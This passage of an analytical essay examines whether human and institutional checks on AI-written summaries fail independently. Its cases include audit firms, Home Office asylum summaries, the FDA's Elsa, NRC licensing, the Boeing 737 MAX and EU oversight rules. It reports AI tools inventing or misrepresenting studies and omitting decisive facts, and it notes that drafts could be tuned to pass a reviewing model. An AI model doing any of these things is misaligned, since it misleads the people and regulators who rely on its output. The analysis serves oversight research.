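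The models also differed in what they kept. Lee and colleagues compared four summarising models in pairs and found that the two summaries of a document led to the same decision about 75% of the time. Some models' summaries led to more optimistic decisions and others to more pessimistic ones. Two auditors who use different summarising models would therefore share fewer omissions than two who read the same summary. If the omissions were fully independent, the joint miss rate in the earlier example would fall from 9.9% to 3.3%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because all four models lost decision-relevant information and may often drop the same caveats.

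A reader can't judge from a summary alone how much it leaves out. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts. The participants couldn't reliably tell which ones a model had written, although they were confident in their guesses. They gave the highest ratings to abstracts that a person had written and a model had then edited. The ratings covered qualities such as how clear and trustworthy an abstract seemed, and an abstract can score well on both while leaving out the paper's main limitation.

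### What audit firms measure and what their regulator advises

To find out whether summaries make its audits worse, an audit firm would need to compare audits done with and without them. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the UK's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) formally measured how the automated tools they already used affected audit quality. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it. Afterwards, they mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences. The FRC understood that the firms wanted to develop ways to measure the effect on quality.

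The review doesn't show that the tools did any harm, and it provides little information about summaries. It covered technology for assessing risks and gathering audit evidence, such as programs that search a company's accounts for unusual entries. The FRC left out generative AI, the kind that writes text, because firms at the time used it only to assist staff, for example through chatbots. The firms supplied their information in spring 2024 and may have changed their practices since. But if they hadn't measured the effect of tools that some had used for years, they had no existing method for measuring the effect of a summary.

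FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which came out in March, deals with these newer tools directly. It names three risks to the quality of an audit:

- The output may be deficient. The guidance lists omissions and distortions among the possible faults, alongside invented facts, bad reasoning and inconsistencies.
- The auditor may misuse a sound output. For instance, a tool might correctly summarise every lease in a set of contracts, and an auditor might take this for a summary of the contracts as a whole and overlook other obligations.
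- The firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even if the tool works and the auditor uses it as instructed. A tool that examines every contract may provide weaker evidence about each one than a person who examines a sample, and the method might overstate what the tool has established.

In the formula, the first risk raises s. The second can also raise s even when the tool works correctly, because a summary of leases is meant to leave out everything else.

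The guidance describes a hypothetical firm that uses a model to summarise the minutes of a client's board meetings. The tool first divides the minutes into numbered passages. The model summarises each meeting, looks for themes that emerge only across several meetings, and combines the results. It is instructed to include a matter when in doubt and to cite the passage behind every statement. The auditor must then read the original minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate.

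This last requirement handles omissions much better than the citations do. A citation lets the auditor check a sentence in the summary, but a matter the model left out has no citation to check. The hypothetical firm considered a more complex tool that might have made reading the minutes unnecessary. It decided that current models might not be reliable enough and that the auditor could gain enough confidence more efficiently by reading the minutes.

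Even so, an auditor who reads the summary first may catch fewer of its omissions than one who reads only the minutes, just as the NHS readers caught fewer of the AI's misses when they had its prompts. In the example, the auditor also reads most closely the cited passages that are surprising or affect the risk assessment, so a matter missing from the summary gets only the ordinary reading. The guidance does mention that a reviewer might form an independent view and compare the output with it. A firm could get more from the same hours if the auditor noted the important matters in the minutes before opening the summary.

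In a second example from the guidance, the tool does more on its own. A model extracts signs of risk from a client's sales contracts, a program turns those signs into a score for each contract, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody routinely reviews how the tool classified each contract. If the model misses an unusual refund clause, the contract may never reach an auditor, and having a second auditor examine the selected contracts wouldn't help.

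The hypothetical firm relies on tests before release, other audit work that covers the same revenue, and staff who watch for signs that the tool is sorting contracts badly. That may be reasonable for an audit, which aims to find errors large enough to matter in the accounts as a whole. It would be harder to defend for drug safety reports, where a single missed case can be the one that would have revealed a harm. The other audit work helps only if it doesn't depend on the same extracted text.

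### How auditors treat work they didn't do

The formula takes the readers' miss rates, m₁ and m₂, as given, but these can change when an auditor receives a finished analysis. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, gave 173 experienced auditors in the Netherlands a fictional case about a company with growing sales. Most received five charts. Four were consistent with the growth, but the fifth showed a steep fall in measures such as the number of customers and employees. A company that reports more sales with fewer customers may be inventing some of those sales.

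The charts were identical for all the auditors. Some auditors first answered questions about how they would build the charts, so that they felt involved in the work. Others learned that a colleague had built the charts, and some of these also received a memo explaining how.

| How the auditor came by the charts | Asked for more testing | Raised the warning sign with the client or their own manager |
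|---|---|---|
| Took part in developing them | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited them | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited them with a memo | 34% | 47% |

Inheriting the charts halved the share of auditors who wanted more testing. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of ownership, which auditors who inherited the charts did report. In the 2023 paper, the rise from 26% to 34% with a memo was small enough to be chance, but NC State's press release on the published version, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025), presents it as a substantial improvement. The memo did clearly increase the share of auditors who raised the warning sign, from 21% to 47%.

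Another group received no charts and worked from the underlying figures, which were available to everyone. In this group, 53% raised the warning sign, compared with 21% of those who had inherited the charts. This group also spent about 40% longer on the information than the auditors who had helped develop the charts. This is the closest the experiment comes to comparing source documents with a summary. However, a colleague, not a model, had supposedly made the charts, and nothing was missing from them.

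The decisive fact was on the page in this experiment, so the results bear on m, the chance that a reader misses a fact that is there, and not on s, the chance that the summary leaves it out. If inherited work doubles both readers' miss rates from 10% to 20%, the joint miss rate in the earlier example rises from 9.9% to 12.6%. A memo might reverse that rise, but it can't reduce the 9% that comes from the summary's omissions.

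Other experiments seem to point the opposite way, because auditors gave too little weight to advice from AI. Commerford and colleagues (2022), cited by Holmstrom and Peters in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, found that auditors relied less on contradictory evidence from an AI system than on the same evidence from a human specialist.

*Coping with Changing Skill Requirements* (2025), by Mark Peecher and three colleagues, reports two experiments in which auditors received advice from specialists who relied on AI to different degrees. Auditors who felt insecure about their digital skills discounted the advice more, and thought less of the specialist's competence, when the specialist had relied more on AI. The advice was good, so discounting it was a mistake. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026)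 explains that some participants first wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. Those who wrote about their strengths discounted the advice less.

The two sets of results are compatible. An auditor who inherits an analysis may fail to follow up a warning in it, and an auditor who distrusts AI may dismiss a warning that came from a model. Both failures leave a real problem unexamined, so we should not expect distrust of AI to cancel out the effect of inheriting work.

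Distrust doesn't necessarily protect against omissions either. An auditor who doubts a summary still doesn't know what it left out, so the doubt helps only if it leads them to open the source documents. An audit firm that wants to know whether its staff's scepticism is useful should check how often they open those documents, which a survey of their trust in AI wouldn't show.

There is very little direct evidence on auditors who work from model-written summaries. None of the experiments discussed here gave auditors such a summary with an important fact missing. Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments in which auditors either complete a loan-loss task themselves or have generative AI complete it, to test whether using the AI lowers auditors' motivation and the quality of their judgement in later work. The paper reports no results, and the proposed experiments don't include a test of omissions.

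An audit firm could run the missing experiment with its own staff. One group would read each client's board minutes, a second would read only a model's summary of them, and a third would have both. For half the clients, the summary would leave out a matter that should affect the audit. If the third group caught the omitted matters as often as the first, the FRC's arrangement for board minutes would work as intended. If the third group caught far fewer, the firm would know that its auditors had the minutes but weren't reading them independently.

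### Who supplies the evidence in an audit of an AI developer

Outside auditors will soon face the same problem at AI companies. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided which controls the auditors should check for.

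How much protection an audit adds depends on what the auditor can see and who decides that. An auditor might receive several kinds of evidence, each with its own gaps:

| Evidence | Who selects it | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's written safety report | The developer | Anything the report leaves out |
| Interviews and written answers | The auditor chooses the questions and the developer the answers | Problems the auditor didn't know to ask about |
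| Records that the developer hands over | The developer | Whatever is in the other records |
| Direct access to search the original records | The auditor | Events that no system recorded |
| The auditor's own tests of the model | The auditor | Behaviour that appears only in real use |

An auditor with only the first three may write a careful and honest opinion that repeats the developer's mistakes. Two audit firms with the same safety report would probably agree with each other because they share a source, as two readers of the drug maker's page would. A public official who relied on the auditors' summary would be one step further from the records. This can happen even if the developer hides nothing, since its own staff may never have seen the missing fact. Direct access can reveal more. The evaluation group METR reported in October 2026 that outside evaluators with direct access found gaps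 in a developer's monitoring.

Access to earlier records matters more when the evidence has passed through several summaries. Suppose a developer's AI agents carry out a million tasks a month. A monitoring model reads the record of each task and writes a short description, a second model turns the descriptions into weekly summaries, and staff use those to write a quarterly report. If each step drops 9% of the important facts that reach it, the quarterly report lacks about 25% of them. Two auditors who each independently overlook 10% of what is in the report would both miss 25.4% of the important facts. If they started from the short descriptions and still each overlooked 10%, they would both miss 9.9%.

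The loss may differ from step to step. A striking event will probably make it through all three steps, while a pattern of small irregularities could be lost at the first. The FRC's guidance describes a similar risk within a single AI system, where information becomes distorted as it passes between components, even if each one works as it should. A developer could estimate the total loss by planting a few serious but inconspicuous incidents in the original records and checking whether they appear in the quarterly report.

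No auditor can read a million records, so the auditor will need software too, and probably a model. If the developer's model reads them, it may share blind spots with the monitoring model and the agents, and the audit could repeat the errors it was supposed to find. A model from another company would probably reduce that overlap without removing it. The auditor should at least write the model's instructions and give it the original records, because a search of the developer's summaries can find only what the monitoring model included.

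The contract also affects what an auditor will ask for. A developer that selects and pays its auditor can decline to renew the contract, so the auditor has a reason not to press for records the developer would rather not share. The auditor doesn't have to risk the relationship to get the original records if the contract already guarantees access to them. But if it promises only "relevant information", the developer decides what is relevant, and the audit can have omissions from the start.

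## Judging whether a regulator's check is independent

A company can drop an auditor who asks for awkward records, but it can't choose its regulator, and most regulators can demand records or stop a sale. The regulator therefore seems to have the most legal independence of these checks, but it can still miss the same errors as the company if it reads the company's summaries, accepts its tests or reasons from its assumptions.

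### One assumption behind every check on the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the nose seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing considered one sensor enough because it assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and counteract it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and required less analysis of what could trigger the software.

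The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by having its test pilots experience the stabiliser movement by itself in a simulator. Boeing didn't simulate a failed sensor, which also shakes the control column and sets off false warnings about speed and altitude, so the test was much easier than what the two crews faced. Boeing kept the four-second assumption even though, as a committee of the US House of Representatives later found, one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic.

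The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Separate groups each received only part of the information about the software, so it was hard for anyone at the FAA to understand what the change meant.

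The assumption also affected what pilots learned. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA staff responsible for training agreed without knowing how far Boeing had extended the software. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those staff.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the existing procedure. According to the House committee, the FAA's own analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly within ten seconds. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened four months after the first.

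Boeing's hazard assessment, the FAA's certification, pilot training and the order after the first crash all relied on pilots reacting quickly to a failure that Boeing had never fully reproduced in a test, so they were not four independent checks. A realistic test would probably have exposed the flaw in that assumption. It wasn't the only cause of the crash, as Indonesian investigators also blamed a badly calibrated replacement sensor, among other things. Before the aircraft returned to service in November 2020, FAA pilots flew it themselves, and airline pilots from several countries tried out the revised training in simulators.

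The drug maker might similarly assume that its physician will notice any conclusion the records don't support. Its developers could tolerate more errors from the model because a physician signs every report. The regulator could accept the arrangement for the same reason, and the physician's training might never mention that the model omits information. If nobody has measured how often she catches such errors, all three decisions depend on the same guess that she will catch them.

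Someone judging a regulator's check can ask four questions. Each has an easy answer that proves very little:

| Question | Answer that proves little | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the regulator read source documents? | It has the legal power to demand them | A log of which files its staff opened, and in how many cases |
| Does it run its own tests? | It reviewed the company's results | Test cases and a pass mark that the regulator chose, with the raw results |
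| Does it use the same models as the company? | The two tools have different names | The underlying model and version of every tool, including any that staff use without permission |
| Does it rely on the company's assumptions? | Several departments approved them | The experiment behind each assumption, and who ran it |

### Source documents or the company's account

A drug regulator has the advantage of seeing reports about many patients, which evens out random mistakes but can't correct mistakes that all point the same way. Suppose the regulator expects 10 reports a year linking a drug of this kind to liver failure, and the true number for a new drug is 30. If the company's model misfiles a random tenth of them, 27 remain and the excess is obvious. If the coding manual makes the model attribute 18 of them to alcohol, the regulator counts only 12. Chance alone would produce 12 or more about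 30% of the time when 10 are expected, so nobody would investigate.

The regulator would be more likely to notice the problem if every company made this mistake. If all of them blamed alcohol in 60% of such cases, the expected number would fall from 10 to 4, and 12 reports would stand out again. But the expected number would fall only if the regulator calculated it from recent reports with the same distortion. If it used reports from before companies adopted AI, the expected number would still be 10.

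To find the problem, the regulator would have to request a random sample of hospital letters and decide for itself what caused each injury, because more detailed summaries from the company wouldn't reveal it. Even 50 letters might be enough, since the manual affects so many of these cases.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The British Home Office uses a language model to condense the transcript of an asylum claimant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer, into a short summary for the caseworker who decides the claim. This is a public decision process, not a regulator's review of a company, but an omission from the summary can get past later checks in the same way.

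The Home Office tested the tool between May and October 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less per case reviewing the transcript. Only 26 users answered a survey, and about six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

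The evaluation also compared a sample of decisions made with and without the tool and found no difference in quality. But specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the comparison measured the tool together with full human screening. A department that drops the screening can't assume the result still holds.

Since the tool came into general use on 27 April 2026, specialists have checked only a sample of its summaries. In October, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (Open Rights Group, 2026), a critical report by a British campaign group, described error rates higher than those in the pilot. The figures come from the Home Office's own reply to a freedom of information request about quality checks since the rollout. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) sets them out. Of 203 summaries checked, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Illingworth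 doesn't explain the other 19, which may have been waiting for a second opinion. Summaries that fail or raise doubts go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had been through one failed again.

The 22% could easily mislead because it rests on the first reviewers' judgment, and the second reviewers passed 26 of the 56 summaries they saw. Counting only the 30 that failed both reviews lowers the figure to 15% of the sample. With 203 summaries, even a perfectly random sample would also leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way on the 22%.

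The 9% and the 22% also measure different things. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary for missing information. Illingworth found in the Home Office's reply that, since the rollout, a summary fails if specialists judge that it doesn't help a caseworker get an overview of the case, or if it scores 2 or lower for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for this can't fail a summary by itself. A specialist might still judge a summary unhelpful because of a bad omission, but a fluent and accurate summary that lacks one decisive fact could pass. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence about s, the chance that a summary omits the fact that matters.

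The sample is also far too small to protect claimants. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked about 0.3% of roughly 70,000 cases between April and July. The true share is uncertain because the 70,000 is an estimate of cases handled, and the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced. If it produced only 20,000, the sample was representative, and 15% of summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers received about 3,000 unfit ones. A sample of 203 can reveal a problem, but somebody then has to fix the tool or screen every summary again.

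The department argues in its defence that the summary doesn't replace anything. Norris (2026), the minister responsible at the time, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that caseworkers can't use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. Quality checks on decisions also cover whether the caseworker considered every document. If caseworkers do read the whole transcript carefully, they can catch anything the summary leaves out.

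Critics doubt that they do. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved were minutes of reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes slightly too far, because caseworkers may have read every page faster once they knew the outline. If 23 minutes was a 32% saving, reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it, so they still spent a good deal of time on the transcripts. But they may also have skipped pages, and the times were self-reported. The Home Office could find out by giving caseworkers summaries that omit an important fact and counting how many notice. An audit firm could run the same test with board minutes.

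*AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by Alsherif and Deen (2026), adds that caseworkers don't have to check a summary against the original material. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because caseworkers can be required to read all the evidence without being required to compare the summary with it. The lack of a required comparison matters because a caseworker who reads the summary first may then look for what it mentions, as radiologists did with AI prompts. The pilot summaries also gave no page references, so a caseworker who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it.

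The Home Office asked users in interviews whether the summaries had influenced their decisions, and none thought so. But people are poor judges of what influences their decisions, and a user who didn't know that a summary had left out a fact couldn't report the effect of the omission.

The quality checks are a weak safeguard. *An inspection of asylum casework*, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's report covering June to December 2025, found that the department aimed to check 2% of decisions routinely. In the year to October 2025, 54% of the decisions checked were satisfactory by the inspectors' count. Another 40% had serious weaknesses although the outcome was probably right, and 6% were probably wrong. Some units weren't carrying out the required checks on their own quality assessors. The tool wasn't in general use then, so it can't explain these results. But the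 caseworkers and assessors who are supposed to catch the model's omissions were already struggling.

Claimants are best placed to notice an omission because they know what happened. They can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them specifically that it has used AI. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. That is very few for a failure rate of 15% or 22%, so caseworkers can't be reporting most of the faults that specialists find.

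In March 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group warned of "a significant risk" that caseworkers relying on summaries would overlook relevant evidence. The courts can correct some of these mistakes on appeal if the judge checks the sources. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* describes a tribunal judge who looked for a policy note that the Home Office had cited when it refused a Moroccan woman's claim, and couldn't find it. No one has proved that AI invented the note, but a judge who read only the refusal letter would have had no reason to doubt that the note existed. Omitted evidence is harder to catch on appeal because the letter contains no reference to it for the judge to check.

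### Running its own tests

So far, the Home Office has mostly tested its own tool. According to an earlier ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, evaluation specialists at the Cabinet Office reviewed and agreed the pilot's methods. Their review is useful because outsiders can spot a badly designed comparison. But it didn't make the test independent, since the Home Office still chose the cases, judged the summaries and collected the results. Open Rights Group found no plans for an independent audit.

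In a more encouraging example, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) developed a way for a bank supervisor to check banks' documents itself. Their paper, *Supervisory screening with large language models*, published by the Bank for International Settlements in August, deals with Additional Tier 1 bonds, which are meant to absorb losses when a bank gets into serious trouble. The bank then stops paying the holders, writes the bonds off or turns them into shares. International and national rules set out when this should happen, and each bank's prospectus contains the terms investors have agreed to. If a prospectus differs from the rules, nobody may notice until the bank is failing and investors go to court.

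The procedure uses language models to compare a prospectus with the capital rules and ranks possible differences for a supervisor to examine. Perez-Cruz and colleagues applied it to prospectuses from the largest European banks. They also tested it on anonymised documents from two banks whose bonds had already led to disputes, Credit Suisse in Switzerland and Yes Bank in India. It found differences between the rules and the prospectuses that had mattered in those disputes.

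This arrangement avoids several of the problems above. The supervisor starts with the prospectus that investors received, so the bank can't leave out a clause by supplying a summary instead. The supervisor also chooses the rule for comparison and runs the test. Because the procedure points to particular passages, a person can read both texts and decide whether they differ.

Two past failures are too few to measure a miss rate. A procedure that catches only half of such cases would have a one in four chance of catching both. Removing the banks' names makes a model less likely to recall what it has read about the disputes, but the model might still recognise distinctive wording from a famous prospectus. Supervisors also need to know how many harmless differences they would have to read to reach an important one. If they have time only for the first 20 on the list, they will miss a serious difference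 ranked 35th.

A fairer test would use a larger set of prospectuses that experts had already compared with the rules by hand, including some with no important differences. The supervisor should also have people read a random sample of the passages that the procedure ranked low, to find out which kinds of clause it overlooks.

The drug regulator could adapt the method by comparing companies' safety reports with hospital letters. This would be harder than with prospectuses, because the letters contain medical judgments as well as rules and definitions. The comparison would fail if the regulator used the companies' own extracts instead of the letters themselves.

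### When a regulator's tool is unreliable

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, launched an internal chatbot called Elsa in June 2025. The next month, CNN reported that three FDA employees said Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said he hadn't heard those concerns and that staff didn't have to use the tool. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up.

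These accounts are worrying, but they don't show that the FDA had lost its independence from drug companies. If Elsa invents a study, the company's model is unlikely to have invented the same one. The fault could make the FDA miss more errors or reject a good drug, without making it miss the same errors as the company. The FDA can also share the company's misses when Elsa works correctly. Elsa could summarise the drug maker's report on the liver case without a mistake, and the FDA's reviewer would still know nothing about page four of the hospital letter.

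Fixing one fault may therefore do little to fix the other. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), a law firm's alert, quotes the FDA's assurance that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Looking up each study that Elsa cites would expose the invented ones, and comparing its summary with the company's submission would expose its omissions. Neither check would reveal what the company had left out of the submission.

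The 2026 version of Elsa can generate documents, analyse data and run custom agents. The FDA has also combined more than 40 data sources into a platform called HALO, and describes Elsa as sitting "on top of our data". It has separately launched a single system for monitoring reports of harm from medicines and other products. If reviewers can search all of this easily, they may find evidence that the company didn't select, such as a report that the patient's own doctor sent directly to the FDA. But these sources aren't all independent of one another. If most of what they hold about a drug came from its maker, several can share the same omission.

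Hogan Lovells advises companies to make their summaries and main tables easy for AI to process, with consistent terms and conclusions that reviewers can trace to the underlying data. This should also help human reviewers. But a company could also revise its drafts until a model similar to the FDA's raises no objections, which would favour drafts whose flaws the model misses. The FDA could guard against this by keeping some of its review questions private and changing them from time to time.

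Hogan Lovells still considered it unclear to what extent Elsa invents citations or misrepresents findings. Neither the 2025 accounts nor the FDA's description of its safeguards gives an error rate for the 2026 version. To get one, the FDA could have reviewers check old applications with known problems, both with and without Elsa, and count how many problems they find.

### Establishing whether two sides share a model

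In US nuclear licensing, both applicants and the regulator may soon use AI. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports on a demonstration by the Department of Energy, two national laboratories, Microsoft and a company called Everstar. Everstar's tool, Gordian, drafted a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, work that would normally take a team of people four to six weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides on licences, is also adopting AI to help its staff with reviews.

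It would be easy to conclude that one model will write the applications and then approve them. The published facts don't support that:

| | Gordian | SimplifAI, the NRC's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Drafts a licence chapter | Answers questions from NRC staff |
| Underlying model | Nuclear News doesn't name it | An OpenAI model |
| Documents it uses | Safety analyses by experts, the NRC's document database, federal regulations | NRC documents |
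| Stage | Demonstration for a generic reactor design | In use since August 2025 |

The details about SimplifAI come from FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Microsoft's part in the drafting project doesn't show which model did the drafting, because Microsoft offers models from several developers. The NRC was also testing models from OpenAI and Google, and most of its AI projects were still pilots in March 2026. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot as in use, and states that AI doesn't replace professional judgment. Nothing in these accounts suggests that NRC staff have used SimplifAI to review a chapter that Gordian wrote.

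The two tools appear to share some reference material, since Gordian could search the NRC's document database and SimplifAI answers from NRC documents. Much of that overlap is unavoidable, because applicants have to follow the regulations that the NRC enforces. The overlap becomes a problem if both tools rely on the same mistaken passage in an old safety evaluation. An NRC engineer could catch the mistake by recalculating the result, but might get the same mistake back by asking SimplifAI whether the NRC has accepted the figure before.

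In the demonstration, Gordian also had trouble distinguishing a safety limit, which a reactor must not exceed, from an operating range, within which it normally runs. Suppose a reactor normally runs at up to 700 degrees and has a safety limit of 900. A draft that gives 900 as the top of the operating range would remove the 200-degree margin. The NRC could plant errors like this in trial chapters and give them to its staff, some with SimplifAI and some without. If SimplifAI missed the same errors that Gordian tends to make, the NRC would have evidence of an overlap, regardless of which models the two tools used.

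Such a test is more informative than comparing suppliers, because models from apparently unconnected companies can give the same wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues found. Two copies of one model can also miss different errors if they have different documents and tasks.

An official inventory may also omit tools that matter. The immigration inspectors found that asylum staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the department didn't permit Copilot for that work. A regulator that asks only about approved software could miss the model its own reviewers use most.

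The two sides can share assumptions even if they use different models. Experts wrote instructions for Gordian on how to match each part of the chapter to the regulations and how to check the result. The Department of Energy wants a formal working group with the NRC on AI-assisted licensing, and the NRC could learn a lot about Gordian's faults from it. But if the NRC adopted Gordian's instructions as its review checklist, neither side would notice if the experts had misread a requirement, which is the same problem as with the drug maker's coding manual. The NRC can join the group and still write its own checklist from the regulations.

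### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Many of these arrangements depend on a person to read a model's output and stop its errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some safety components of regulated products and certain systems used in areas like education, criminal justice and asylum.

The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the law calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time EU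 law has named a cognitive bias.

The Act's requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as asylum, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act doesn't bind the British Home Office when it decides asylum claims in the UK. The drug maker's model is probably not high-risk, since writing safety reports isn't on the list.

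Even where Article 14 applies, it requires a provider to make awareness of automation bias possible, but not to show that users catch more errors as a result. A warning on the screen and a page in the manual might satisfy the wording, although trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still did worse when the model's advice was wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the law places the specific duty on automation bias only on the provider. The provider designs the screen, but the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases each person must handle and what happens to someone who disagrees with the output. These conditions can cause automation bias too. For example, a hospital could buy a well-designed system and then give its doctors 30 seconds per case. Another article does require the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

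Enforcement is also difficult. To prove that someone relied too much on a system, an authority needs to know the right decision and what that person would have decided alone. In an asylum claim, it may be impossible to establish either with certainty. Hiding the system's output from a random half of caseworkers, as in the test with physicians, would show its average influence, but judging whether that influence was harmful would still require cases where the right decision is reliably known.

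Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule has an exception for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate under other laws. Even when the rule applies, two officers who separately compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested match could easily make the same mistake.

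For most high-risk systems, the details will depend on technical standards meant to help companies comply. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could also require the provider to publish how many of the system's real errors users catch when they see its output first, and how many when they judge the case without it. Article 14 doesn't require either number, so a buyer who wants them will have to require them in the contract.

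## Choosing changes that make the checks fail separately

Once the drug maker has figures for its own checks, it can calculate which change is worth paying for. Suppose that, when every check has the decisive fact, self-review misses 50% of errors, the physician 30%, the auditor 20% and the regulator 40%. Suppose also that the model's one-page report omits that fact for 9% of errors, and that a check relying on the page can't catch those. The joint miss rate then depends on how many checks rely on it:

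| Checks that rely on the page | Calculation | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 1.2% |
| Auditor and regulator | 0.5 × 0.3 × (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.2 × 0.4) | 2.4% |
| Physician, auditor and regulator | 0.5 × (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4) | 5.6% |
| All four | 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 10.1% |

The model has the hospital letter during self-review, so it belongs in the last row only if it overlooks the same fact when reviewing as it did when writing.

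In that row, omissions account for 9 of the 10.1 percentage points. Changes that leave the omissions alone therefore achieve very little:

| Single change, starting from 10.1% | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| The auditor reads the source documents | 2.9% |
| The physician reads the source documents | 3.8% |
| The regulator reads the source documents | 4.7% |
| Self-review stops overlooking the same facts | 5.6% |
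| The model omits half as many decisive facts | 5.6% |
| A fifth check, with a 20% miss rate, reads the page | 9.2% |
| The auditor halves his own miss rate but still reads the page | 9.5% |

Sending the auditor to the source documents recovers the most errors because he misses the fewest. If he overlooks a fifth of the facts that the page omitted, the 9 points shrink to 1.8. But omitted facts may be unusually hard to find. If he overlooked half of them, the joint miss rate would be 5.6%, and the physician would be the better choice if she still overlooked only 30%. The company should therefore send whoever is best at finding omitted facts.

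The table also assumes that the auditor reads every report, but he reads only a sample. If he reads 5% of them, the joint miss rate over all errors is 14.2% before any change. Having the auditor check the source documents lowers it only to 13.9%, while having the physician check them lowers it to 7.9%. The auditor can still uncover a fault that the company then fixes everywhere, but his reading directly protects few patients.

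### Having people judge before they see the model's answer

A physician who opens the hospital letter may still copy the model's mistake if she has already read the model's conclusion, so the company can hide that conclusion until she has recorded her own.

An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) shows that the order in which people see information matters even without AI. People estimated a quantity after seeing background information and an anchor, a number that tends to pull estimates towards it. When people saw the anchor first, their estimates were on average 51% as far from it as the true value was. When they saw it after the background information, the figure was 68%. Showing the anchor later therefore weakened its pull but didn't eliminate it.

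The physician's first answer should stay on record. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates before seeing the AI's, but still moved them about halfway towards it, whether or not that made them more accurate. If the drug maker lets the physician replace her first answer without a record, it could lose much of the benefit of asking her first.

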